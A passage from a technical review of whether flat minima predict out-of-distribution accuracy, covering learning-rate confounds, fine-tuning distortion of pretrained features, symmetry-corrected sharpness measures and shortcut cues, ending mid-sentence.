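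Raising the learning rate can also keep lowering sharpness after it has stopped improving accuracy. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 80.7% with a rate of 0.01 and fell to 60.9% with a rate of 0.1, while sharpness kept falling. The paper attributes the lost accuracy to unstable training. On MNIST, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.05 cut sharpness from 73,102 to 168 and raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.5%. These are single runs with in-distribution test data, but they show that low sharpness can simply reflect a high learning rate.

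### The chain proposed for the CLIP models

Among the 72 CLIP models, flatter ones tended to have higher OOD error. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that this happens because of the learning rate used in fine-tuning:

1. A larger learning rate leads to a flatter solution.
2. It also changes CLIP's pretrained features more.
3. Those features are more robust to distribution shift than the new ones, because CLIP learned them from a much larger dataset than ImageNet.

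Flatter models would then do worse under shift even if flatness itself did no harm.

Andriushchenko and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. Part of the evidence comes from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), in which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for 10 epochs at learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. The two models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. Raising the rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy under shift by 8. Someone choosing the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy would therefore pick a less robust model.

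The learning rate would need a strong relationship with both sharpness and error to explain the whole correlation. Partial Kendall's tau estimates what remains between sharpness S and error E after accounting for the learning rate η:

τ(S, E | η) = [τ(S, E) − τ(S, η)·τ(E, η)] / √[(1 − τ(S, η)²)(1 − τ(E, η)²)].

On ImageNet-A, the correlation (τ) between sharpness and error was −0.58 without logit normalization. If the learning rate had a τ of −0.76 with sharpness and 0.76 with error, controlling for it would leave almost no correlation. If those values were −0.5 and 0.5, a correlation of −0.44 would remain, though other settings, such as the number of epochs, could explain some of it. Andriushchenko and colleagues could not check whether the correlation disappears at a fixed learning rate, because the CLIP pool has no clear groups of models with matching settings.

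The BERT models differed only in their random seeds, so the learning rate can't explain their correlations, which were as low as τ = −0.58 on one part of HANS.

The learning rate may also affect sharpness differently across fine-tuning setups. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) found that low learning rates preserved the flatness of pretrained convolutional networks, while freezing layers made sharpness jump. In the CLIP pool, by contrast, low learning rates were associated with sharper solutions. If a correlation between sharpness and OOD accuracy comes from the learning rate, it could therefore change sign between setups.

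### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how fine-tuning can lower OOD accuracy. It compares fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a network's final layer, or head, and leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

To see the problem, suppose the correct answer for an input (x₁, x₂) is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so it already equals the correct answer. A new head multiplies the feature by v, which starts at 0. Every training example has x₂ = 0.

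Linear probing raises v to 1, which gives the right answer for every input. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until v·b₁ = 1, but never changes b₂, because x₂ is always zero in the training data. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The network then computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, which fits all the training data but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero. Adaptive sharpness is the same for both solutions, because here it depends only on v·b₁.

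The distortion in this example happens even with an extremely small learning rate. It comes from starting with a bad head, and training the head first avoids it. Kumar and colleagues tested this remedy with several pretrained networks on ten distribution shifts:

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

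Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which were designed to closely match the original test sets. Choosing the learning rate and stopping point by OOD accuracy, which isn't possible in practice, raised fine-tuning only to 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, so a better learning rate was not enough to close the gap.

They also measured how far the features moved on a dataset of animal photos. Ordinary fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for OOD images. Training the head first reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

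Moving back toward the pretrained weights can recover the lost accuracy. With a larger CLIP network, Wortsman and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.4% to 68.6%. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning gave 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets. This fits the idea that fine-tuning had moved the network too far, although averaging also combines the two models' different features.

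### How much accuracy comes from pretraining

Pretraining also largely determines which images a fine-tuned CLIP network gets right. Teterwak and colleagues gave each DomainBed image an alignment score, which measures how closely CLIP, before fine-tuning, matches the image to its correct label. After fine-tuning, accuracy was almost zero on some images with low scores and close to perfect on those with high scores. The score predicted accuracy much better than did the image's similarity to its nearest match in the pretraining data.

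They then removed images with very low scores, which often had wrong labels, and images with very high scores, which often contained the label as text. They divided the remaining images at a score of 0.21.

| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| SAGM | 73.2 | 46.9 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
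| Fine-tuned with target data | 91.0 | 75.8 |

SWAD removes 26% of ERM's errors on well-aligned images but only 8% on poorly aligned ones. SAGM, which trains for flatness directly, gains 2.1 points on the well-aligned images and nothing on the others. In these experiments, flat-minima methods mostly help preserve what the network learned in pretraining. Some of the poorly aligned images are also inherently harder, since accuracy on them is 15 points lower than on well-aligned images even after training on the target domain.

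This makes domain generalization results harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the task's standard definition does not address pretrained weights, which may carry information about the test domain. Teterwak and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that such contamination substantially affects results.

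Pretraining can produce a positive or negative correlation between flatness and accuracy when a pool mixes networks with different starting points. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k made transformers more accurate but sharper, while in the speech deepfake study a pretrained system was flatter and more accurate than one trained from scratch. This confound disappears among copies of a single pretrained network. The alignment score doesn't help compare these copies, because it ranks images rather than models.

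### Correlations within and between training recipes

Among the CIFAR-10 ResNets, flatter networks did better on ordinary test images only within groups with the same augmentation and Mixup settings. Even that correlation may be due to the learning rate, which varied within each group. The next table adds the learning rate to the earlier invented example, with two seeds for each combination of recipe and learning rate.

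| Recipe | Learning rate | Seed | Sharpness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Plain | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 6% |
| Plain | 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| Plain | 0.01 | 2 | 4 | 7% |
| Augmented | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 1% |
| Augmented | 0.1 | 2 | 6 | 2% |
| Augmented | 0.01 | 1 | 7 | 4% |
| Augmented | 0.01 | 2 | 8 | 3% |

Flatter networks look worse across all 28 pairs (τ = −0.29) but better within each recipe (τ = 0.67). In the four pairs that share both a recipe and a learning rate, the flatter network performs better in two and worse in two, so τ is zero. Sharpness therefore adds no information here beyond the recipe and the learning rate.

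*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) compared small convolutional networks that differed in only one setting. It tested them on corrupted and perturbed CIFAR-10 images, and used many measures to predict the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on those images. For one architecture, many measures did no better than chance when only the learning rate differed. Several sharpness measures were more reliable when only weight decay differed. A good average correlation is therefore little help in choosing a learning rate.

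### In-distribution accuracy as the baseline

Anyone choosing between models can usually measure their in-distribution accuracy, which often predicts OOD accuracy well by itself. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found strong correlations between the two on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photos. The correlations held across architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training lengths. They were weaker on some CIFAR-10-C corruptions and on a dataset of tissue images.

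To separate robustness from general accuracy, Wortsman and colleagues use a quantity called effective robustness:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy),

where β is the trend for ordinary models trained on the in-distribution data. If models with 80% accuracy on ImageNet usually score 60% on sketches, a model that scores 80% and 65% has an effective robustness of 5 points. Sharpness is a useful addition only if it predicts this difference.

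Few studies of sharpness make that comparison. Vedantam and colleagues did, and found that sharpness added no predictive power beyond source error across the DomainBed models. The BERT results, which were also unfavorable to flatness, are close to a matched comparison because all the copies have nearly the same MNLI accuracy. For the other pools, Andriushchenko and colleagues correlated sharpness with OOD error without adjusting for in-distribution accuracy. The studies that found positive results on rotated digits and speech deepfakes didn't adjust for it either.

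Nakai and colleagues compared sharpness with validation accuracy as ways to choose a model. They used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets. Regret is 0 if the chosen network had the smallest gap in its set between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images, and 1 if it had the largest.

| Basis for choosing | Average regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the input gradient | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
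| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097 to 0.196 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122 to 0.275 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |
| Validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 |

This is one of the better results for sharpness under shift, but its interval overlaps heavily with the interval for validation accuracy. The study did not test whether combining sharpness with validation accuracy works better than using validation accuracy alone.

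Nakai and colleagues caution that a small gap does not imply high OOD accuracy. A network that scores 70% in training and 60% on corrupted images has a smaller gap than one that scores 100% and 80%. The problem is probably minor here, because they considered only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. A wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so at most about 1.4% of the training answers can be wrong. But they did not fix this threshold in advance, and it could have affected which measures performed best.

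### Where in-distribution accuracy fails

Sharpness would be most valuable where in-distribution accuracy is a poor predictor of OOD accuracy, as in fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues found no correlation between the two across their methods, and the CLIP experiments with different learning rates show how far they can diverge. But sharpness also failed to predict OOD accuracy for the fine-tuned CLIP models.

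Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct label, can also make the usually positive correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy negative. They proved a lower bound on OOD error for a linear classifier under these conditions.

The choice of benchmarks may make in-distribution accuracy look like a more reliable predictor of performance under shift than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that in many popular test sets, misleading cues do not change in a way that hurts networks relying on them. Such a network can then do well on both in-distribution and shifted test data.

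Averages over a whole test set can hide failures too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a search method called OODSelect to find groups of OOD images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. For example, if a better model scores 55% instead of 60% on 55% of the images, but 90% instead of 70% on the rest, its overall accuracy is still higher, at 70.8% instead of 64.5%. A search for such groups is likely to find some by chance, so it matters that the images in these groups were also related in meaning.

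Agreement between networks is a stronger alternative to sharpness for predicting OOD accuracy when unlabeled images from the new domain are available. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimates OOD accuracy from how often pairs of networks make the same prediction on those images. This method outperformed earlier ones even on shifts where in-distribution accuracy did not track OOD accuracy.

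### A test of whether sharpness adds information

One way to settle the question is to fit a regression to a large pool of models:

logit(OOD accuracy) = a + b·logit(in-distribution accuracy) + c·log η + d·S + recipe effects,

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), η is the learning rate and S is sharpness. If sharpness has information of its own, d should have the same sign in different pools, and including S should improve predictions for models and shifts that played no part in the fit.

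The main difficulty is that sharpness and the learning rate are closely related. If their correlation is 0.9, estimating d to a given precision takes about five times as many models as it would if they were uncorrelated. The regression could also understate the causal effect of flatness. A high learning rate may help partly because it flattens the solution, and holding the rate fixed would remove that benefit from d.

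Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by training many copies from the same pretrained weights with the same recipe and learning rate, varying only the seed, and keeping those with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy. With about 90 copies, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of τ = 0.2. They would need to repeat the test on several shifts, including some where in-distribution accuracy is known to predict poorly.

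Andriushchenko and colleagues picked their 50 BERT copies at random from an existing set of 100, so measuring the sharpness of the other 50 would show whether the correlation of τ = −0.58 replicates.

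## Would a better measure of sharpness predict?

One defence of flatness is that it does matter but has been measured badly. Ordinary sharpness changes when the weights are rescaled, a fault that adaptive sharpness fixed. If similar faults explain why adaptive sharpness predicts OOD accuracy so poorly, removing them should reveal the expected correlation.

The defence requires a single correct measure of sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this in a model simple enough to solve by hand and found that the right measure depends on the data.

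### Two solutions and two measures

A diagonal linear network predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … , where each coefficient is the product of two weights, β_i = u_i·v_i. It is the earlier two-weight network with more inputs. With squared error, the curvature of the loss in u_i is v_i², so the curvature depends on how β_i is split between the two weights.

Andriushchenko and colleagues remove this dependence by letting u_i move in proportion to √(|u_i|/|v_i|) and v_i in proportion to √(|v_i|/|u_i|). (Their paper prints the two factors the other way round, but only this order gives their result.) Squaring the scale for u_i and multiplying by its curvature gives v_i²·|u_i|/|v_i| = |β_i|, and v_i gives the same. For small ρ, at a minimum, with uncorrelated inputs of unit size and the loss ½ × squared error, the two kinds of sharpness become

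S_avg ≈ ρ²·Σ|β_i| and S_max ≈ ρ²·max|β_i|.

Average-case sharpness is therefore the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. Both depend only on the function the network computes. Low average-case sharpness favors sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero, while low worst-case sharpness favors dense solutions, in which the coefficients have similar magnitudes.

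With uncorrelated inputs, only one set of coefficients minimizes the loss, so we need correlated inputs to compare two solutions. Take two training examples, x = (1, 0.6, 0.6) with y = 2.2 and x = (0, 0.8, −0.8) with y = 0. The sparse coefficients (2.2, 0, 0) and the dense coefficients (1, 1, 1) both fit them exactly. The table gives each sharpness value divided by ρ², and the expected squared error on new inputs whose three features vary independently with unit variance.

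| | Sparse solution | Dense solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute coefficients (average-case sharpness) | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Largest coefficient | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Worst-case sharpness, allowing for the correlated inputs | 2.2 | 1.72 |
| Error if the true signal is (2.2, 0, 0) | 0 | 3.44 |
| Error if the true signal is (1, 1, 1) | 3.44 | 0 |

Average-case sharpness is lower for the sparse solution and worst-case sharpness is lower for the dense one, so which measure is right depends on whether the true signal is sparse or dense. The choice of scaling matters just as much. The usual adaptive scaling moves each weight in proportion to its size, which makes average-case sharpness the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is 4.84 for the sparse solution and 3 for the dense one, so the average-case ranking reverses. Both scalings avoid the rescaling problem, so avoiding it is no reason to prefer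 either.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 diagonal networks, each with 200 coefficients, on data from a signal in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The rescaled Hessian trace, which approximates the sum of absolute coefficients, predicted test loss well (τ around 0.8) and better than the ordinary trace did. The largest eigenvalue could even rank the networks in the opposite order to the trace. So a good measure exists here, but finding it required knowing that the signal was sparse. Andriushchenko and colleagues think finding one for a vision transformer on a dataset like ImageNet would be extremely hard.

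### When the target follows another signal

The two solutions in the example agree on every input in the plane spanned by the two training inputs, so they have the same error on test data from that plane. They disagree on any input outside it. For x = (1, 0, 0), the sparse solution predicts 2.2 and the dense one predicts 1, and the source data don't determine which is correct.

Suppose that one target domain follows the sparse signal and another follows the dense one. A measure computed from the source data and the weights gives each solution a single number, so it ranks the solutions the same way for both targets and must be wrong for one target. This is true of any such measure, however carefully corrected, and of validation accuracy on the source domains.

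Despite this argument, a measure of sharpness could still predict performance under shift, because real targets are not arbitrary. It could do well if the same kind of solution did well on most of them. That is an empirical question, and the results on HANS are a bad sign, because the correlation between average-case sharpness and error changed sign from one part of the test to another.

### Symmetries that adaptive sharpness misses

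In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) make the most developed case for a better measure of sharpness. They argue that adaptive sharpness fails for transformers because it accounts for only some of the weight changes that leave the network's function unchanged.

The changes that adaptive sharpness misses are in a transformer's attention layers, which determine how much each part of the input draws on every other part. An attention head multiplies the input by two matrices, W_Q and W_K, which affect the result only through their product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q by W_Q·A and W_K by W_K·(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves that product unchanged. Adaptive sharpness accounts for these replacements only when A rescales the columns of W_Q without mixing them.

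The effect appears in the four-weight model f(x) = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂)·x, trained on the single example x = 1, y = 2 with half the squared error as the loss. All weights with q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ = 2 compute the same function, but their adaptive sharpness can differ. For small ρ, it is ρ²·[(q₁k₁)² + (q₂k₂)²].

| q₁k₁ | q₂k₂ | Function | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | f(x) = 2x | 2ρ² |
| 2 | 0 | f(x) = 2x | 4ρ² |
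| 11 | −9 | f(x) = 2x | 202ρ² |

This is the original rescaling problem in a new form, and the measured sharpness can again become as large as you like. In the transformers that da Silva and colleagues studied, A is a 64 × 64 matrix, and adaptive sharpness accounts for only the 64 diagonal entries out of 4,096. Each attention head also has a similar symmetry between two other matrices.

Their remedy, geodesic sharpness, treats all the weights related by such a matrix as a single point. It makes three changes to adaptive sharpness:

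1. It measures the size of a perturbation relative to the whole matrix, in a way that A does not affect, instead of entry by entry.
2. It excludes perturbations that only move between equivalent weights.
3. It perturbs the weights along geodesics, the counterpart of straight lines in a curved space, which it approximates with a second-order correction.

The formula reduces to adaptive sharpness when it omits the curvature correction and only has to account for simple rescaling. The adaptive rule still applies to layers without attention.

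### The corrected measure and its changing sign

Da Silva and colleagues tested geodesic sharpness on the same 72 CLIP models that Andriushchenko and colleagues used, on 35 of the BERT copies, and on 50 diagonal networks with a sparse true signal. They tried two ways of measuring distance, which gave similar results. The table gives τ between geodesic sharpness and the generalization gap. For the diagonal networks, they used the test loss as the gap. A positive value means flatter models had smaller gaps.

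| Pool | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83, −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71, −0.70 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28, 0.38 |

The correlations are stronger in all three pools, so the correction captures something that adaptive sharpness misses. On BERT, most of the improvement came from the new way of measuring a perturbation's size. Restoring the old measure reduced τ to −0.15 and 0.01.

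But the correlation is negative in two of the three pools. Among the CLIP models, τ = −0.71 means that the flatter of two models had the larger gap about 85% of the time. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is of limited use for prediction until someone can explain why the sign changes.

The worked example may explain the result for the diagonal networks. Geodesic sharpness is a worst-case measure, and one of its two versions has been shown to depend on the largest coefficient at a perfect fit. When the true signal is sparse, good solutions have a few large coefficients, so they look sharp. For the CLIP models, the learning rate is a plausible cause. Low rates go with sharper solutions in this pool, and a model whose weights have barely changed from CLIP's may also fit the training images less closely, which would make its gap smaller.

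None of these tests used OOD data, so the result is not yet evidence that a corrected measure predicts accuracy under shift. Learning the correlation's changing sign from source validation data would have failed for adaptive sharpness in the CLIP pool, where the correlation with error was slightly positive on ImageNet but negative under shift. A direct test would take little extra work, because Andriushchenko and colleagues have already measured OOD errors for the CLIP models and for 50 BERT copies, and geodesic sharpness takes only slightly more compute than adaptive sharpness.

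Even a success there would not fully explain the earlier failure, because adaptive sharpness was also a poor predictor of performance on corrupted CIFAR-10 images for ResNets, which have no attention layers.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness after removing symmetries and proves that if training is stable at a solution, the solution is flat in this sense. It also proves that this flatness limits how quickly the network's output changes with its input, which in turn limits the generalization gap. The limit on how quickly the output changes is the most relevant to distribution shift, but like the bounds of Zou and colleagues, it mainly helps with small changes.

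### A measure that changes when the predictions do not

Correcting one symmetry can leave others in place. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines a shortcut for computing relative flatness, a measure that weights the curvature in the last layer by the size of that layer's weights. For one example, the shortcut is

‖W‖²·‖h‖²·(1 − ‖p‖²),

where W holds the classifier's weights, h is the list of features it receives and p is the list of predicted probabilities. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class raises all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. But ‖W‖² changes, and the shortcut changes with it.

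Suppose a classifier has one feature, h = 1, and three classes with weights 1, 0 and −1, so ‖W‖² = 2. Adding 10 to each weight gives 11, 10 and 9, which raises ‖W‖² to 302. The predictions don't change, but the network now looks 151 times sharper. A less artificial example is fixing one class's weights at zero as a reference, as some people do. Opazo proves that this doubles the shortcut on average over the possible reference classes, compared with weights that average to zero. Subtracting the mean weight vector from every class's weights fixes this problem, which the exact form of relative flatness doesn't have.

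Adaptive sharpness does have this fault, because it lets larger weights move further. In the three-class example, its average-case version rises about 170-fold. Geodesic sharpness uses the adaptive rule outside the attention layers, so it has the same fault.

It is unclear how much this distorts published comparisons. Under plain gradient descent on the usual classification loss, the gradients for the different classes add up to zero, so the mean weight vector never changes. Networks that start with the same classifier would therefore keep the same mean. Opazo's proof shows that the shortcut can't be a property of the predictor, but it doesn't show that the fault caused the poor correlations under shift.

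Another result in the paper bears more directly on shift. Other researchers had used the shortcut to guarantee that the loss on an example would rise by no more than a stated amount if the input moved by less than a stated distance. They included curvature but left out slope because they took the slope to be zero at a minimum. But only the average slope over the training data is zero there, so the slope on a single example may not be.

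Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all at x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best fit gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. The slopes of the three losses average to zero, though none is zero. Moving one of the examples with label 1 from x = 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times what the formula allows.

The same thing happened in real networks. Opazo took five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and moved the features of 2,048 test images, each in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The missing slope term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term for a move of 0.1% of the features' length, and about equal to it for a move of 1%. A natural shift would usually do less harm than a move in this worst direction. But when a shift pushes many images the same way, the slopes no longer cancel, and no measure of curvature at the training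 minimum will reveal that, however well it handles symmetries.

### Sharper networks that do better on corrupted images

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* rejects the defence altogether. It argues that sharpness reflects how complex the network's learned function is, and that a good solution to a hard task may need to be sharp.

Its main experiments compare a plain training recipe with versions that add SAM, data augmentation or weight decay. For each of ten seeds, every version starts from the same weights and sees the data in the same order, so differences between recipes do not come from the starting point. Two of its sharpness measures are unaffected by rescaling layers. One is relative flatness in its exact form. The other is the Fisher–Rao norm, which is based on how fast the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion. Higher values of both mean a sharper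 solution. These are the averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0 | 58.6 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 58.6 | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 66.3 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2 | 67.1 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 68.8 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
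| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 71.4 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

In 14 of the 15 pairs of recipes, the sharper one was more accurate on corrupted images, so τ between sharpness and error is −0.87. With the Fisher–Rao norm, τ is −0.60 on CIFAR-100 and −0.47 on TinyImageNet. By these measures, SAM produced sharper solutions than plain training on both CIFAR datasets, but SAM alone did not on TinyImageNet.

These results are strong evidence against using flatness to choose between recipes, but weaker evidence that sharpness helps under shift, because the sharper networks were also much better on ordinary images and their advantage shrank under corruption. Augmentation with SAM scored 18.8 points higher than plain training on ordinary images and 12.8 points higher on corrupted ones.

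The sharpness values may also largely reflect how closely each network fits the training images. The plain network got all of them right, with an average loss of about 0.0001. The augmented one got about 1% wrong, and each error has a loss of at least 0.69, so its average loss is at least 0.007, about 70 times the plain network's. Confident correct predictions make the loss flatter, and neither measure corrects for this. Repeating the comparison with normalized scores, or at equal training loss, would show how much of the difference in sharpness remains.

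Varying SAM's radius gave a less regular pattern:

| SAM radius | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 72.0 | 58.6 | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 73.3 | 60.1 | 0.023 |
| 0.005 | 74.2 | 61.0 | 0.082 |
| 0.025 | 77.4 | 64.2 | 0.065 |
| 0.05 | 79.4 | 66.3 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 83.5 | 68.5 | 8.71 |
| 0.5 | 62.9 | 52.8 | 14.8 |

The sharpest network was the least accurate on corrupted images, and the second sharpest was the most accurate. The flattest was slightly more accurate than the network trained the plain way. Choosing the flattest or the sharpest network would therefore have missed the best one, whereas accuracy on ordinary images ranked all seven networks in the same order as accuracy on corrupted images.

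A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests what sharpness may be measuring. The researchers trained networks to separate points on two circles, one inside the other, with a smaller gap between the circles each time. Every network classified the test points perfectly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. A small shift matters more when the gap is narrow. If the circles have radii of 1 and 0.9, an outer point that moves inward by 0.06 is already closer to the inner circle. Sharpness was therefore a sign of fragility that test accuracy did not reveal. But the gap was a property of the data, so the experiment does not show that a flatter network trained on the same circles would handle a shift better.

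## Do flat solutions rely on features that survive the shift?

Two networks can fit the same training data perfectly using different rules, and a shift can break one rule but not the other. Even a perfect measure of sharpness would then predict OOD accuracy only if networks that use the rule that still works tend to be at flatter minima.

### A classifier that can use shape or background

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows (y = 1) from camels (y = −1). In training, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so the shape s and the background b both equal y. At test time the backgrounds are swapped, so b = −y. A network can read the background from a few pixels, but it has to combine several features to recognize a shape. A simple model of this difference uses two weights for the background and six for the shape:

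f = u₁u₂·b + v₁v₂v₃v₄v₅v₆·s.

With the loss ½(f − y)², the model fits the training data whenever the two products add up to 1. At such a point the loss curves in only one direction, so the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian are equal. In the table, the weights within each product are equal.

| Solution | Ordinary curvature | Adaptive curvature | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
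| Background only | 2 | 2 | −y, always wrong |
| Shape only | 6 | 6 | y, always right |
| Three-quarters background, one-quarter shape | 2.10 | 1.5 | −0.5y, always wrong |
| Background only, signal ten times as strong | 20 | 2 | −y, always wrong |

The background rule is flatter than the shape rule because it depends on fewer weights. The mixture in the third row is the flattest solution by the adaptive measure, and it also gets every swapped image wrong. A stronger background signal makes the background rule look sharper than the shape rule, but only by the ordinary measure.

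As with the sparse and dense solutions, the ranking by sharpness stays the same whichever cue the shift breaks. If the backgrounds still predicted the label in the test set and the shapes were misleading, the background rule would be the right one.

### Simple cues and the loss around them

The toy model assumes that the simpler rule needs fewer weights. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested something close to this with real networks. They built training sets in which several cues each determine the label. In one set of simple drawings, the first class might contain only small red triangles and the second only medium green squares. They then tested the networks on mismatched combinations, such as a small green triangle, to see which cue the networks used. With three classes, a network that relies entirely on color scores 100% when the correct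 labels follow color and 33.3% when the labels follow any other cue.

A fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, each trained from ten random starting points, all relied overwhelmingly on color, although the ResNet also picked up some of the other cues. On photographs of faces, the preference among cues was weaker, with ethnicity favored most, then gender, then age.

To examine the loss around the other rules, Scimeca and colleagues had to force networks to learn them. They trained on all combinations of the cues, labeled by the chosen cue alone, and did the same for color to keep the comparison fair. They plotted the loss on the original training set along two random directions in weight space. The surface was flatter and wider around color solutions and narrower around orientation solutions. Among the face networks, the ethnicity solution was slightly flatter than the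 age solution.

They also estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest ResNet that could learn it with under 1% training error. To measure the size of a solution's basin, they moved its weights, retrained the network for 50 epochs, and checked whether it still relied on the same cue.

| Cue | Parameters needed | Order of preference | Order of basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
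| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The orders agree except for scale and shape. Scimeca and colleagues explain the pattern with an earlier theoretical result that random weights produce a given function f with probability at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. If a = 1, adding ten bits to the description lowers this limit by a factor of 1,024. Simple rules would then fill much more of the weight space than complicated ones, and training would find them more often.

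The evidence about flatness itself is fairly weak because it consists of plots along random directions, without a sharpness value or a correction for rescaling. Orientation is also a much harder task, so some of the steepness could come from how well the network had learned it. The basin measurements are more systematic, but they show where retraining leads, not how quickly the loss rises.

Even if the pattern is real, a simple cue isn't necessarily misleading, and color is no less valid than shape in these training sets.

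### Different rules along one valley

Networks that rely on different features can also belong to the same connected region of low loss. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, whose position indicated the class. ResNet-18 networks trained with the boxes relied on them, while those trained without the boxes ignored them. The straight line between the weights of one network of each kind crossed a region of high loss, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match. But they easily found a curved path between the two along which the loss stayed low.

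Scimeca and colleagues found similar curves between their color and orientation solutions. The training loss stayed near zero along them, while the network switched from one cue to the other, usually abruptly. The network relied mainly on color until close to the orientation end.

A path along which the training loss never rises can lead from a network that uses shape to one that uses the background. This is a serious problem for sharpness as a predictor, because sharpness measures how steeply the training loss rises around one point on the path. It doesn't measure how the network's behavior on other data changes along the path, since that change doesn't affect the training loss.

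The results also matter for repairing a network that relies on a misleading cue. A straight path of low loss usually connects a fine-tuned network to the original, and Lubana and colleagues argue that networks connected this way tend to rely on the same features. Fine-tuning on clean images may therefore not stop the network from relying on the cue.

### Separate basins on HANS

Language models can learn different rules even when no one deliberately adds a cue to the training data. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT trained with different seeds, apparently the same 100 from which Andriushchenko and colleagues drew their 50.

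For each pair of copies, they computed the MNLI loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The barrier height is the furthest the loss rises above a straight interpolation between the losses at the two ends. Their own measure, the convexity gap, is the largest barrier height on any segment of the line. If the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.40, 0.34, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.40, the barrier height is 0.04, but the convexity gap is 0.10 because the middle loss is 0.10 higher than the losses on either side.

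Grouping the copies by this gap produced two clusters:

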